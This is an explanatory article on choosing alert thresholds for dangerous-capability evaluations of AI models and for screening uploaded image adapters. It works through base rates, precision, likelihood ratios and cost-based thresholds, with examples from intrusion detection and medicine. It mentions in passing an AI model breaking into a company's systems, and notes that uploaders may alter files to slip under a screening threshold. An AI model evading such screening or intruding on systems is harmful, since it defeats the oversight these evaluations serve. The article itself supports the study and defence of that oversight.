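# Setting alert thresholds for AI evaluations when many benign systems also exceed them

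## What is an alert threshold, and why do benign systems cross it?

AI developers, governments and websites that host models test AI systems for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. An alert threshold is the lowest score on such a test that leads the tester to send a system for closer review. Reviewers may well find nothing wrong with a system that reaches it. Many ordinary systems do reach it, so a low threshold makes reviewers spend most of their time on systems that pose no unusual danger, while a high one allows some dangerous systems to be released without any review.

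### From a test score to a review

Specialists call these tests dangerous-capability evaluations. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build one. The tester starts with the decision the result will inform, such as whether to release a model, and then identifies a threat, the ability that would make the critical difference to the attacker, and the level at which that ability becomes dangerous. In the paper's example, the attacker is a software developer who works at a power plant or similar site and has no training in cyberattack. The critical ability is moving from one machine to another inside the site's network, and it counts as dangerous once the model's code does this and causes damage 10% of the time. A score can be a success rate like this one, the number of software flaws found from a known list, or a mark on a multiple-choice exam.

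*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts an impressive skill as a dangerous capability only if it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Even then, a score shows only the potential for harm. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that actual harm also depends on where a model runs, what its user intends and which filters its output passes through before reaching the user.

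An alert threshold is easy to confuse with a risk threshold or a capability threshold. A risk threshold is the highest level of expected harm that a decision-maker accepts, stated as likelihood and severity. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give an example from American aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a system could contribute to severe harm and so needs safeguards. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because nobody can yet estimate risk from AI reliably. Most company policies already compare test results with capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*,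 a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

The alert threshold sits a little below the capability threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, places alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than its critical capability levels. Crossing one means that a model may reach the critical level in the foreseeable future. An earlier version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), states more plainly that the alert is meant to flag when a model may reach the critical level before the company's next evaluations. The gap between the two thresholds therefore has to allow for how much models improve between evaluations. Suppose that a score of 80 corresponds to the critical level and that scores rise by about 10 points between rounds of tests. An alert threshold of 75 would be too high, because a model at 74 could pass 80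 before the next round. The threshold has to be 70 or lower.

When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google's staff assess how close it is to the critical level and analyse the risk, with outside experts where needed. They may then apply safeguards or, if they find the model is far from the critical level, move the alert threshold.

### Capability, specialisation and intent

Whether an alert is a false positive depends on what the test is meant to detect. For example, a general-purpose model might trigger an alert because it finds and exploits software flaws as well as a trained specialist, even though its developer sells it as a programming assistant and nearly all its users write ordinary code. The alert is correct if the test is meant to detect capability. It is false if the test is meant to detect harmful specialisation, which is training that directs a model towards a particular harmful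 use. It is also false if the test is meant to detect intended misuse and the user has no harmful plan. A crude model tuned to write fraudulent emails, on the other hand, is harmfully specialised but may score too low to trigger a capability alert.

Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, had to choose among these targets to screen adapters for image generators. An adapter, or LoRA, is a small file of weight changes that specialises a base model, for example towards a subject or style. They chose a factual yes-or-no question, whether somebody trained the adapter directly on material from the forbidden category. They rejected capability as the target because an adapter has no fixed capability on its own. Whether people treat it as harmful depends on its expected use and on what the platform tolerates. One platform might permit adapters with a moderate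 leaning towards adult content but refuse anything that involves minors. A drawback of the chosen target is that an adapter counts as negative if it becomes harmful only when users merge it with another one.

Intent is even harder to determine, because the file doesn't show it. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, collected the descriptions and technical records of 63,288 image adapters from one large platform. Only 21% carried a detailed training record. Another 45% came from software that records little beyond the base model, the length of training and a single trigger word. Uploaders also write their own descriptions, so anyone with something to hide can leave it out. To judge an uploader's intent, a platform needs other evidence, such as the account's behaviour.

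A benign system is one that nobody built, trained or uses for the harm in question, whatever its capabilities. It can still be a true positive if the alert is meant to detect capability, and the strongest general-purpose models often will be. A reported false-alarm rate therefore means little unless its author says what the alert is meant to detect.

### Why benign systems reach the line

The simplest reason benign systems cross a threshold is that attack and defence require some of the same skills. Attackers and defenders both have to find flaws in a program, whether to exploit or repair them, so a test of finding flaws gives both the same score. CSIS cites the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which automated systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the model-hosting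 company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company reported that AI had helped it reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. A model that could do none of this would score lower on a cyber evaluation and would also be less useful to a security team.

General progress in AI raises test scores even when no one is aiming at a dangerous skill. Jin and colleagues tested twelve commercial language models from four families, released over 41 months, on hazardous knowledge in chemistry and biology. Knowledge rose within every family, but resistance to attempts at extracting harmful help diverged across families and differed markedly even among models with comparable knowledge. A threshold based on knowledge alone will therefore tend to sort models by release date, and will be a poor guide to how readily they assist an attacker. If scores keep rising, the test eventually saturates,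 meaning that nearly all new systems score near the top and it no longer separates them. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) provides related evidence from tests of AI agents' safety, listing correlations with general capability among its firmest results. Those tests measure conduct rather than dangerous skill, so the parallel is only suggestive.

Many evaluations also measure a proxy for the ability that matters. In one study that CSIS describes, people without expertise who used an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of AI on completing a multistage procedure. A model could therefore cross a threshold for protocol-writing without making a novice more successful in the laboratory. However, one trial of that size can't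 rule out an effect, especially for models newer than the mid-2025 ones it used.

Cyber evaluations have the same weakness. Gekker and colleagues note that several teams have tested models on tasks from CSAW, a student hacking competition. Some of these tasks call for general computer science, and one amounts to finding a way through a maze. On multiple-choice exams of hazardous knowledge, a model gets the same mark whether it picks the right answer by understanding the subject, eliminating the wrong options or guessing. Memorization also inflates scores, since developers may have trained a model on the test questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this as a growing concern. Other errors make scores too low. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gives cases in which a refusal, a broken server or a web page's check for human visitors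 stops an AI agent for reasons unrelated to its ability.

Some abilities are harmless on their own but harmful in combination. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used innocuous material to show that image models can combine concepts they learned separately. They trained models on pictures of people with blonde hair and on separate pictures of people in eyeglasses, and the models produced blonde people wearing eyeglasses, which appeared nowhere in the training data. The worry is that a model that has learned to depict children, and has separately learned adult sexual content, may be able to combine them. American law forbids developers, reporting hotlines and the public to test this directly by generating the images. Of the groups that Kale and colleagues compare, only law enforcement may do so, and it may lack the money or technical expertise. Developers therefore either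 test substitute concepts or leave the matter untested. A great many image models can depict children, produce adult content, or both, for lawful reasons, and a screen that looks for these abilities separately will send all of those models to review.

Finally, testers set the alert threshold low on purpose, as Google does by placing its alert early. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are not yet among the most advanced, starts with preliminary tests that take few resources and has "pre-hazard" thresholds as well as thresholds for hazardous capability. Google also gives a model extra tools and computing power during the test, so that the score reflects what others might later build with it. These choices give testers more warning time, but they also mean that some models will cross the alert threshold while still below the capability threshold.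 A tester who sees no such crossings has reason to suspect that the alert threshold is too high.

### Screening many systems and testing a few

A platform that hosts other people's models receives a huge number of uploads. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite a figure of hundreds of thousands of new adapters trained in one month on one such platform, CivitAI. The figure comes from a vendor's case study and deserves some caution, but even a tenth of it would be far more than a team of moderators could examine one by one. If one benign upload in a hundred crosses the alert threshold, 200,000 uploads a month would produce about 2,000 needless reviews. The platform did not train the models and usually cannot see the training data. It normally looks for harmful specialisation, since the base models are already public.

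A developer assesses far fewer systems than a platform does. Google assesses the capabilities of a new frontier model before its first release outside the company, and repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version is materially more capable. The company built all of these models itself, and there are few enough that it can put experts on every one. Percentages mean little at this scale. A developer that tests four models and gets two needless alerts has a rate of 50%, but can infer almost nothing from it about the next model. The four results also aren't independent, because the models share data and methods, so once one model has crossed a threshold, its successors probably will too. A developer therefore mostly has to justify its threshold from its understanding of the threat, because it lacks the thousands of past cases that a platform can use to tune one.

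### Counting right and wrong alerts

The standard measures of a threshold come from sorting systems by whether they are harmful, as defined by the chosen target, and whether they crossed the threshold. Suppose a platform screens 1,000 adapters for harmful specialisation and later learns which ones have it. The counts in this example are invented.

| | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or above the alert threshold | 40 | 190 | 230 |
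| Below it | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of harmful systems among all those screened, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Recall is the share of harmful systems that cross the threshold, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign systems that cross it, here 190 of 950, or 20%. *FVH-Bench* (2026), a test of image generators, applies recall and the false-positive rate to single pictures. Precision is the share of alerts that concern harmful systems, here 40 of 230, or about 17%. More than four-fifths of the alerts in this example are therefore wrong, though people often read a false-positive rate of 20% as meaning that a fifth are.

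The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is from a harmful system than from a benign one. For a crossing, it is 80% divided by 20%, or 4. All these figures depend on what the platform screens for. If it had screened for capability instead, some of the 190 benign adapters would count as harmful and every rate would change. The rates would also change if the benign group contained more hard negatives, the benign systems that most resemble harmful ones. In a screen for child abuse material, adapters trained on lawful adult content are an obvious example.

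Moving the threshold changes recall and the false-positive rate together. A higher threshold might flag 30 harmful and 57 benign adapters for review, for a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 6%. The ROC curve plots one rate against the other for every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful system scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means no better than chance. Africa and colleagues checked their method by shuffling the labels on their adapters. The AUROC fell to 0.50, as it should if the classifier had been picking up a real signal.

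High recall alone doesn't show that a threshold separates harmful systems from benign ones, because flagging every system also gives 100% recall. *Safety, or Just Capability?* illustrates this with R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of AI agents' actions are safe. The benchmark labels 52.7% of its 571 records unsafe, so a rule that always answers "unsafe" has perfect recall and scores 0.69 on F1, a common average of precision and recall. Five models that did distinguish safe records from unsafe ones had lower F1 scores.

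## How much does an alert tell you when harmful systems are rare?

When harmful systems are rare, most alerts come from benign ones, even if the test is fairly good. A modest share of the many benign systems can easily outnumber nearly all of the few harmful ones. Precision, the share of alerts that come from harmful systems, therefore depends on how common harmful systems are as well as on the quality of the test.

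### Precision and odds

Among all the systems screened, the share that are harmful and cross the threshold is the base rate times recall. The share that are benign and cross it is one minus the base rate, times the false-positive rate. Precision is the harmful part of the total:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. For the 1,000 adapters in the earlier table, with a base rate of 5%, recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%, it gives 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.19), or 17%.

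The same rule is easier to use with odds, which compare the number of harmful systems with the number of benign ones:

odds after the alert = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio

The odds in the adapter example start at 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio of 4 raises them to 4 to 19, a probability of 17%, as before. The same calculation applies in medicine. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* describes a patient with a 5% chance of a broken wrist bone. The scan detects 85% of fractures and wrongly shows a fracture in 25% of healthy wrists, so its likelihood ratio is 3.4. After a positive scan, the chance of a fracture is about 15%.

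Recall cannot exceed 100%, so the likelihood ratio of an alert cannot exceed one divided by the false-positive rate. If 30% of benign systems cross the threshold, an alert can multiply the odds that a system is harmful by at most 3.3. If one system in 1,000 is harmful, fewer than 0.34% of alerts are then correct. For half of the alerts to be correct at that base rate, no more than about 0.1% of benign systems can cross the threshold.

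### A platform with 100,000 uploads

A hypothetical platform receives 100,000 uploads a month, of which 100 are harmful, and gives each upload a score. Scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 for benign uploads and 2 for harmful ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. This is a respectable test, with an AUROC of 0.92.

The platform sets its alert threshold at 0.5. At that threshold, 93 of the 100 harmful uploads trigger alerts. So do about 31% of benign uploads, which produces 30,823 false alarms. Precision is therefore 0.30%, so reviewers have to examine about 330 flagged uploads for each harmful one they find. Catching the other seven harmful uploads would raise precision to only 0.32%.

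The alerts still carry some information. If reviewers picked the same number of uploads at random, they would expect to find 31 harmful ones instead of 93. About one in 10,000 uploads below the threshold is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 of all uploads.

An upload's score is more informative than the fact that it crossed the threshold. An upload that scores exactly 0.5 is less likely to be harmful than an average upload, because benign uploads are 2.7 times as likely as harmful ones to get that score. A score of 3 is about 55 times as likely from a harmful upload as from a benign one, which raises the chance of harm to about 5%. The likelihood ratio of 3 for an alert is an average over all the scores that trigger one.

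If the test and threshold stay the same and only the base rate changes, the results are as follows.

| Base rate | Harmful uploads | Harmful uploads caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 30,851 | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 93 | 30,823 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 933 | 30,545 | 3% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,332 | 27,768 | 25% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because benign uploads make up at least nine-tenths of the total in every row. Precision rises almost in proportion to the base rate. If half of all uploads were harmful, the same threshold would give a precision of 75%. A developer that tests a few frontier models may be closer to that situation than to the platform's, since many of the models may have the capability being tested.

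### Axelsson's argument from intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before anyone screened AI models. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) considered software that searches a computer network's activity logs for signs of a break-in. He imagined a site with a few tens of workstations that produces a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 20 records in a million show an intrusion.

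If the software detects every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only one benign record in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are correct. If it detects 70% of intrusions, which Axelsson thought more realistic, the figure falls only to 58%. The false-alarm rate matters far more. Axelsson grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each and supposed that the site could tolerate 100 false alarms a day, or one per 1,000 events. There would be at most two real alarms a day, so about 2% of alarms would be correct.

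Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit intrusion-detection software more than missed attacks do. He recommended comparing the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to detect, because the usual comparison, with the number of benign events, makes almost any detector look good. In the published results he checked, several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than his scenario allowed, although a few came close to the target.

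Axelsson's argument also depends on a claim about people, for which the evidence is weaker. A security officer could investigate three alarms a day even if one were false, but Axelsson believed that frequent false alarms would teach the officer to ignore them all. He knew of no experiments with security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. Paid moderators whose whole job is to review alerts might tolerate much lower precision. Whether a platform should ask them to depends on the resources reviews take and the harm that missed systems cause.

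Two decades later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found little improvement. Most machine-learning detectors still raised false alarms on roughly one benign event in 100, and very few had rates as low as one in 1,000.

Stamp (2022) faced this problem in *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*. Attackers often misuse programs that come with Windows, and Stamp trained models to recognise malicious commands to 16 of these programs. In testing, precision averaged 99.8% and recall 99.0%. The models also detected all 83 malicious commands in a simulation, though some of the 83 came from the training data. Microsoft's own antivirus software detected eight.

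Stamp then ran the models on a live stream of commands from many computers. The models raised far more false alarms than expected, which Stamp attributed to the base rate. The test results support this explanation. For one Windows program, rundll32, the reported accuracy and recall imply that about half of the test items were malicious, whereas malicious commands are a tiny fraction of the commands on a working computer. But Stamp doesn't report the number of false alarms, so we can't rule out that the false-positive rate also rose because the live commands differed from the benign ones in the test. Stamp recommended filtering the results before they reach analysts, and preferred extra false alarms to missed attacks.

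### Why people expect more from an alert

People regularly confuse the chance that a harmful system triggers an alert with the chance that a system that triggers an alert is harmful. Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, describe a well-known study in which researchers asked physicians how likely it was that someone who tested positive for a disease had it. The disease affected one person in 1,000, and the test gave a false positive in 5% of healthy people. The correct answer is about 2%, which 18% of the physicians gave. Another 45% answered 95%, apparently ignoring how rare the disease was.

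Psychologists long explained such answers as neglect of the base rate, but Johnson and Tubau point out that errors vary with the wording of the question and that some people make the opposite mistake, answering with the base rate alone. Wording the problem as counts of people makes it easier, because readers can see that the sick people who test positive are a small part of everyone who tests positive. In one study with unusually good results, 72% of participants correctly answered a version of the disease problem in counts. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* cites a meta-analysis in which 76% of participants, medical professionals among them, still failed to work out what a positive test meant. A platform that tells its moderators to expect "93 harmful uploads among 30,916 alerts" will probably mislead them less than one that quotes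 a recall of 93%, but some moderators may still draw the wrong conclusion.

### What makes the base rate hard to know

The formula needs a base rate, and Axelsson admitted that his own was subjective. Estimates can differ widely even for a problem that many people study. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) reports four estimates of the share of Android apps that are malicious: about 6% from a security company, 8% from an academic study, 6–10% from Google, and 18.8% from records in a large public collection of apps. The invented platform's test would have a precision of 16% at the lowest estimate and 41% at the highest. The extended *TESSERACT* (2024) gives 16.3% for a later version of the same collection and advises researchers to reassess the ratio regularly.

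Undetected cases are one source of the uncertainty. A platform that reviews only alerts learns nothing about the harmful uploads below its threshold, so it can calculate precision but not recall or the base rate. *Machine Learning in Cyber-Security* (2018) warns that security companies and their customers therefore pursue precision, because they can see it improve. They demand higher confidence before raising an alarm and don't notice the additional cases they miss as a result.

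Reviewers could look for the missing cases by examining a random sample of all uploads, whatever their scores. This takes a lot of work when harm is rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 uploads contains one harmful upload on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. Finding no harmful uploads in a sample would still be compatible with a base rate of up to about 0.3%. Reviewers would also have to recognise the harmful uploads.

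Wrong labels cause further errors. Pendlebury and colleagues labelled an app benign if no antivirus program flagged it and malicious if at least four did, and they excluded the roughly 13% in between. This made the labels more reliable, but a detector in use has to handle doubtful apps too. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) say that researchers must not remove uncertain cases from test data, because the remaining sample no longer represents what the detector will face.

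When harm is rare, a few wrong labels have a large effect on a test's measured precision. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the invented platform's supposedly benign uploads is actually harmful. That adds about 100 harmful uploads and doubles the base rate. A much better test that caught almost every harmful upload and flagged only 0.1% of benign ones would raise about 300 alerts, of which 200 would be correct. The platform would count only 100 of these as correct, because the other 100 are labelled benign, and would record a precision of 33% instead of 67%.

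Finally, uploaders may respond to the screening. Arp and colleagues note that changes in attackers' behaviour can alter the ratio of malicious to benign cases over time. On a platform, some uploaders might go elsewhere, which would lower the base rate. Others might alter their files until they score below the threshold, which would lower recall. Some might upload many variants of a rejected file, which would raise the base rate. If the platform's confirmed cases fell from 93 a month to 46, it could not tell from the number of alerts alone whether harmful uploads had halved or the test was missing half of those it used to catch.

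### Why precision on a balanced test set does not carry over

Researchers often test a detector on similar numbers of harmful and benign examples, because harmful ones are scarce and they want enough to measure recall. The precision they measure applies only to that mixture. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, use a hypothetical detector with a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. By Bayes' rule, the same detector has a precision of 99.8% when half of the cases are harmful, 38% when one in 1,000 is, and 6% when one in 10,000 is.

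Pendlebury and colleagues showed the effect on real apps by removing only benign apps from a test set. Recall stayed constant and precision rose. One detector, trained mostly on malware, had an F1 score of 0.96 when 90% of the test apps were malicious and 0.30 when 10% were.

An ROC curve does not show what share of alerts are false, because it plots recall against the false-positive rate, and neither depends on the base rate. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives the example of a detector that catches every harmful case and has a false-positive rate of 1%. Its curve looks excellent, yet if there is one harmful case for every 100 benign ones, half of the alerts are false. Brabec and colleagues show that changing the base rate can also reverse the ranking of two detectors by F1, so a test with equal numbers of harmful and benign cases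 may lead a platform to choose the wrong one.

Pendlebury and colleagues require the test set to have the same share of malware as the real world, but Brabec and colleagues object that this can make the measurements less reliable. To match a base rate of 0.1%, a test with 10,000 benign files could include only ten harmful ones, and a single miss would change recall by ten percentage points. Brabec and colleagues recommend using enough examples of both kinds to measure recall and the false-positive rate accurately, then calculating precision for whatever base rates seem plausible. This makes better use of scarce harmful examples and suits a platform that is unsure of its base rate.

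The calculation requires a very accurate estimate of the false-positive rate. If a test on 1,000 benign files produces no false alarms, the true rate could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, the invented platform would get about 300 false alarms a month and at most 100 correct ones.

Correcting for the base rate also assumes that recall and the false-positive rate will be the same in use as in the test. Arp and colleagues showed how this can fail by testing malware detectors on benign apps from Google's store and malicious apps from Chinese stores, then repeating the test with malicious apps from Google's store. The ratio of benign to malicious apps stayed at ten to one, but recall fell from 96% to 85% for one detector and from 88% to 73% for another. One of the five strongest signs of a benign app had been a web address belonging to Google's store. The detectors had partly learned to recognise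 where an app came from, which correcting for the base rate would not have revealed.

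## How should the costs of false alarms and misses set the threshold?

A threshold with low precision can still be the right one. Examining 330 uploads to find one harmful one may be worthwhile, depending on how much a review costs and how much harm it prevents. A tester can use those two quantities and the base rate to calculate the best threshold.

### Deriving the threshold from expected cost

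Suppose that a system has a probability p of being harmful. If the tester skips the review, the expected loss is p times the cost of a miss. If the tester carries it out, the expected waste is (1 − p) times the cost of a needless review. The review is worthwhile when the loss it avoids exceeds the waste:

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a needless review

Rearranging this gives a rule about odds:

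p ÷ (1 − p) > cost of a needless review ÷ cost of a miss

If a miss is as bad as 1,000 needless reviews, the tester should review any system whose odds of being harmful are better than 1 to 1,000. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, give doctors the same rule for deciding whom to treat. This rule can justify reviewing a system that is almost certainly benign. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that a bank may be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate, because a fraudulent one would cost so much.

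The cost of a miss is the extra loss compared with catching the system, which can be much less than the total harm. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) illustrates this with American estimates for childhood lead poisoning. A missed case cost $6,159, but a detected one still cost $4,361, so missing it added $1,798. A false alarm cost $168, compared with $63 for correctly clearing a healthy child, so it added $105. A miss was therefore as bad as about 17 false alarms, whereas dividing the total cost of a miss by that of a false alarm would have given about 37.

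A test score enters the rule through its likelihood ratio, which multiplies the odds that a system is harmful. The best threshold is the score at which

likelihood ratio = (benign systems ÷ harmful systems) × (cost of a needless review ÷ cost of a miss)

The same condition picks out a point on the ROC curve. The slope of the curve is the gain in recall divided by the rise in the false-positive rate when the tester lowers the threshold slightly. This slope equals the likelihood ratio of the score at the threshold, so the best threshold is where the slope equals the right-hand side of the formula. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, trace this result to 1954 work on signal detection. A steeper slope corresponds to a higher threshold and fewer alerts. The formula assumes that a higher score always means harm is more likely. If some harmful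 systems scored unusually low, for instance because their makers had disguised them, no single threshold would be ideal.

### Applying the rule to the platform

On the invented platform, where 100 of 100,000 uploads are harmful, the likelihood ratio at a score of t is exp(2t − 2). There are 999 benign uploads for each harmful one. If a miss is worth k needless reviews, the best threshold is therefore

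t = 1 + ½ ln(999 ÷ k)

| Needless reviews one miss is worth | Threshold | Benign uploads reviewed | Harmful uploads caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.15 | 1,570 (1.6%) | 44 | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 15,860 (16%) | 84 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | −0.15 | 55,980 (56%) | 98 | 0.2% |

In the last row, the platform reviews more than half of all benign uploads, and its threshold is below the average benign score. This threshold still has the lowest total cost if a miss costs as much as 10,000 reviews. The needless reviews and the two or so misses add up to the cost of 71,700 reviews. Raising the threshold to 1.0 would avoid about 40,000 needless reviews but miss 14 more harmful uploads, raising the total cost to 174,400 reviews. A high false-positive rate therefore doesn't prove that a threshold is too low. To show that it is too low, a critic has to argue that misses cost less, or that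 harmful systems are rarer, than was assumed in setting the threshold.

Kaivanto and Steel also calculated the best threshold for a tuberculosis test. They used a published estimate from 1971 that a missed case was as bad as 400 false alarms, and assumed a fairly weak test. At the American base rate of 0.05%, the best threshold flagged 1.6% of healthy people. In Lusaka province in Zambia, where the base rate was 0.87%, the best threshold flagged 78% of them. They kept the American estimate of 400 for Zambia to isolate the effect of the base rate, so the 78% is an illustration and not a recommendation for Zambian clinics.

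A threshold can also be too low. If a miss is only as bad as 100 reviews, the platform's earlier threshold of 0.5 would create a burden equivalent to 31,500 reviews a month, compared with 10,000 if the platform reviewed nothing.

The platform should apply the rule to uploads that score close to the threshold, because those are the ones a small change in the threshold would add or remove. At a threshold of 0.5, only about one in 2,700 uploads that score almost exactly 0.5 is harmful. If a miss is worth 1,000 reviews, that is too many reviews for each harmful upload found, so the platform should raise its threshold to 1.0. The average across all reviewed uploads is misleading here, because high-scoring uploads raise it to one harmful upload in every 330 reviews.

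### What false alarms and misses cost

A false alarm takes up a reviewer's time and delays the release of a harmless system. Reviewing a hobbyist's image adapter might take a few minutes and delay it by a day, while reviewing a general-purpose model might occupy specialists for weeks as a competitor releases its own. Reviewers also sometimes remove lawful work by mistake. People who screen for child abuse material may suffer distress, although correct alerts probably cause most of it.

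Lost trust is harder to measure. Uploaders who are repeatedly held up for no reason may leave the platform, and reviewers who see little but false alarms may stop taking alerts seriously, as Axelsson feared security officers would. This damage probably isn't proportional to the number of false alarms. The ten-thousandth in a month may do more harm than the tenth, especially once the queue exceeds what reviewers can handle, so a fixed cost per review is only an approximation.

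The cost of a miss depends on how severe the harm would be, how likely someone is to use the system to cause it, and how much of it a review would prevent. A review before a model's weights are published can prevent all the harm the model would add, but a later review can prevent only the harm from new downloads, because nobody can recall the copies people already have. The same model therefore justifies a lower alert threshold before publication than after. Kaivanto and Steel make the equivalent point about disease, that a missed diagnosis may do little harm if no effective treatment exists, even when the illness is severe. A miss is also less harmful if the developer keeps the weights private and offers the model only through its own servers, since it can add safeguards or withdraw the model later.

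The costs of false alarms and misses differ from one system to another. Elkan notes that approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment, so the bank should be more suspicious of large payments. Similarly, a platform could set a lower threshold for uploaders whose files usually attract thousands of downloads.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. In a German loan dataset, the published costs were 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for refusing someone who would have defaulted. But refusing an applicant has the same effect on the bank's cash whether or not they would have repaid, so both refusals should have the same cost. A platform would make a similar mistake if it counted the harm from an upload as a cost of missing it and again as a benefit of catching it. That would double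 the apparent value of a catch and make the threshold too low.

### Reviewing, blocking and reviewers' mistakes

An automatic block harms a benign uploader far more than a review does, so it needs a higher threshold. Suppose that a wrongful block is as bad as 50 needless reviews and a miss is as bad as 1,000. A platform that can only block uploads, not review them, should block when the odds of harm exceed 1 to 20. Its threshold would be 2.96, at which it would block 17 harmful uploads and about 156 benign ones. If it instead blocked everything above the review threshold of 1.0, it would stop 84 harmful uploads but also 15,860 benign ones. Those wrongful blocks would be as bad as 793,000 needless reviews, while missing the 84 harmful uploads would be as bad as only 84,000.

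If the platform does have reviewers, and they make no mistakes, an automatic block saves only review time. Blocking is then worthwhile only when the odds of harm exceed 49 to 1, which corresponds to a score of 6.4. Hardly any uploads would score that high. Swets and colleagues note that a decision-maker who can respond in several ways may set two or three thresholds on the same scale. A policy that sets only one should therefore specify what happens to a system that crosses it.

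Reviewers make mistakes. Suppose they recognise 60% of the harmful uploads they see and wrongly remove 2% of the benign ones. Reviewing a harmful upload then saves the equivalent of about 600 reviews on average, not 1,000. Reviewing a benign upload loses the equivalent of two reviews on average. One is the reviewer's time, and the other comes from the 2% chance of a wrongful removal, which is as bad as 50 wasted reviews. The odds needed to justify a review rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 300, and the best threshold rises from 1.0 to 1.6.

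The worse reviewers are at recognising harm, the higher the threshold should be and the fewer reviews they should do. A review that is less likely to prevent harm is worth less. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives a medical example. A drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect, is worth taking only if the patient's risk is at least 10%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, a 5% risk would be enough. At the new threshold of 1.6, the invented platform sends its reviewers 65 harmful uploads, and they recognise 39. Training would help them recognise some of the other 26. Lowering the threshold to compensate would not, because they already review those uploads.

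### Rules that do not ask for costs

Many testers choose a threshold without estimating any costs. The best-known way to do this is to pick the threshold that maximizes Youden's index, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. The ROC curve has a slope of 1 at that point. On the invented platform, this threshold is a score of 1.0, regardless of the base rate or the cost of a miss.

Youden's index gives equal weight to the two error rates, but one percentage point of the benign systems may be a thousand times as many systems as one percentage point of the harmful ones. In *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, Smits (2010) showed that using the index amounts to treating a miss as being as bad as (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate false alarms. That is 999 false alarms at a base rate of 0.1%, nine at 10%, and one at 50%. People often say that the index treats false alarms and misses as equally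 bad, which is true only at a base rate of 50%. *Context-Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* repeats this description, though it also warns that the index seldom suits real needs. Because the index gives a miss less weight as the base rate rises, Smits finds it hard to imagine a cancer specialist sharing its priorities, which would mean caring less about missing a tumour in men than in women because men have more of them. He still thinks the index can suit screening for a rare disease if a positive result leads only to a doctor's appointment. An alert that leads only to a review is similar. On the invented platform, the index gives the right threshold if a miss is about as bad as 1,000 reviews, but if a miss is only as bad as 100, using the index is worse than reviewing nothing.

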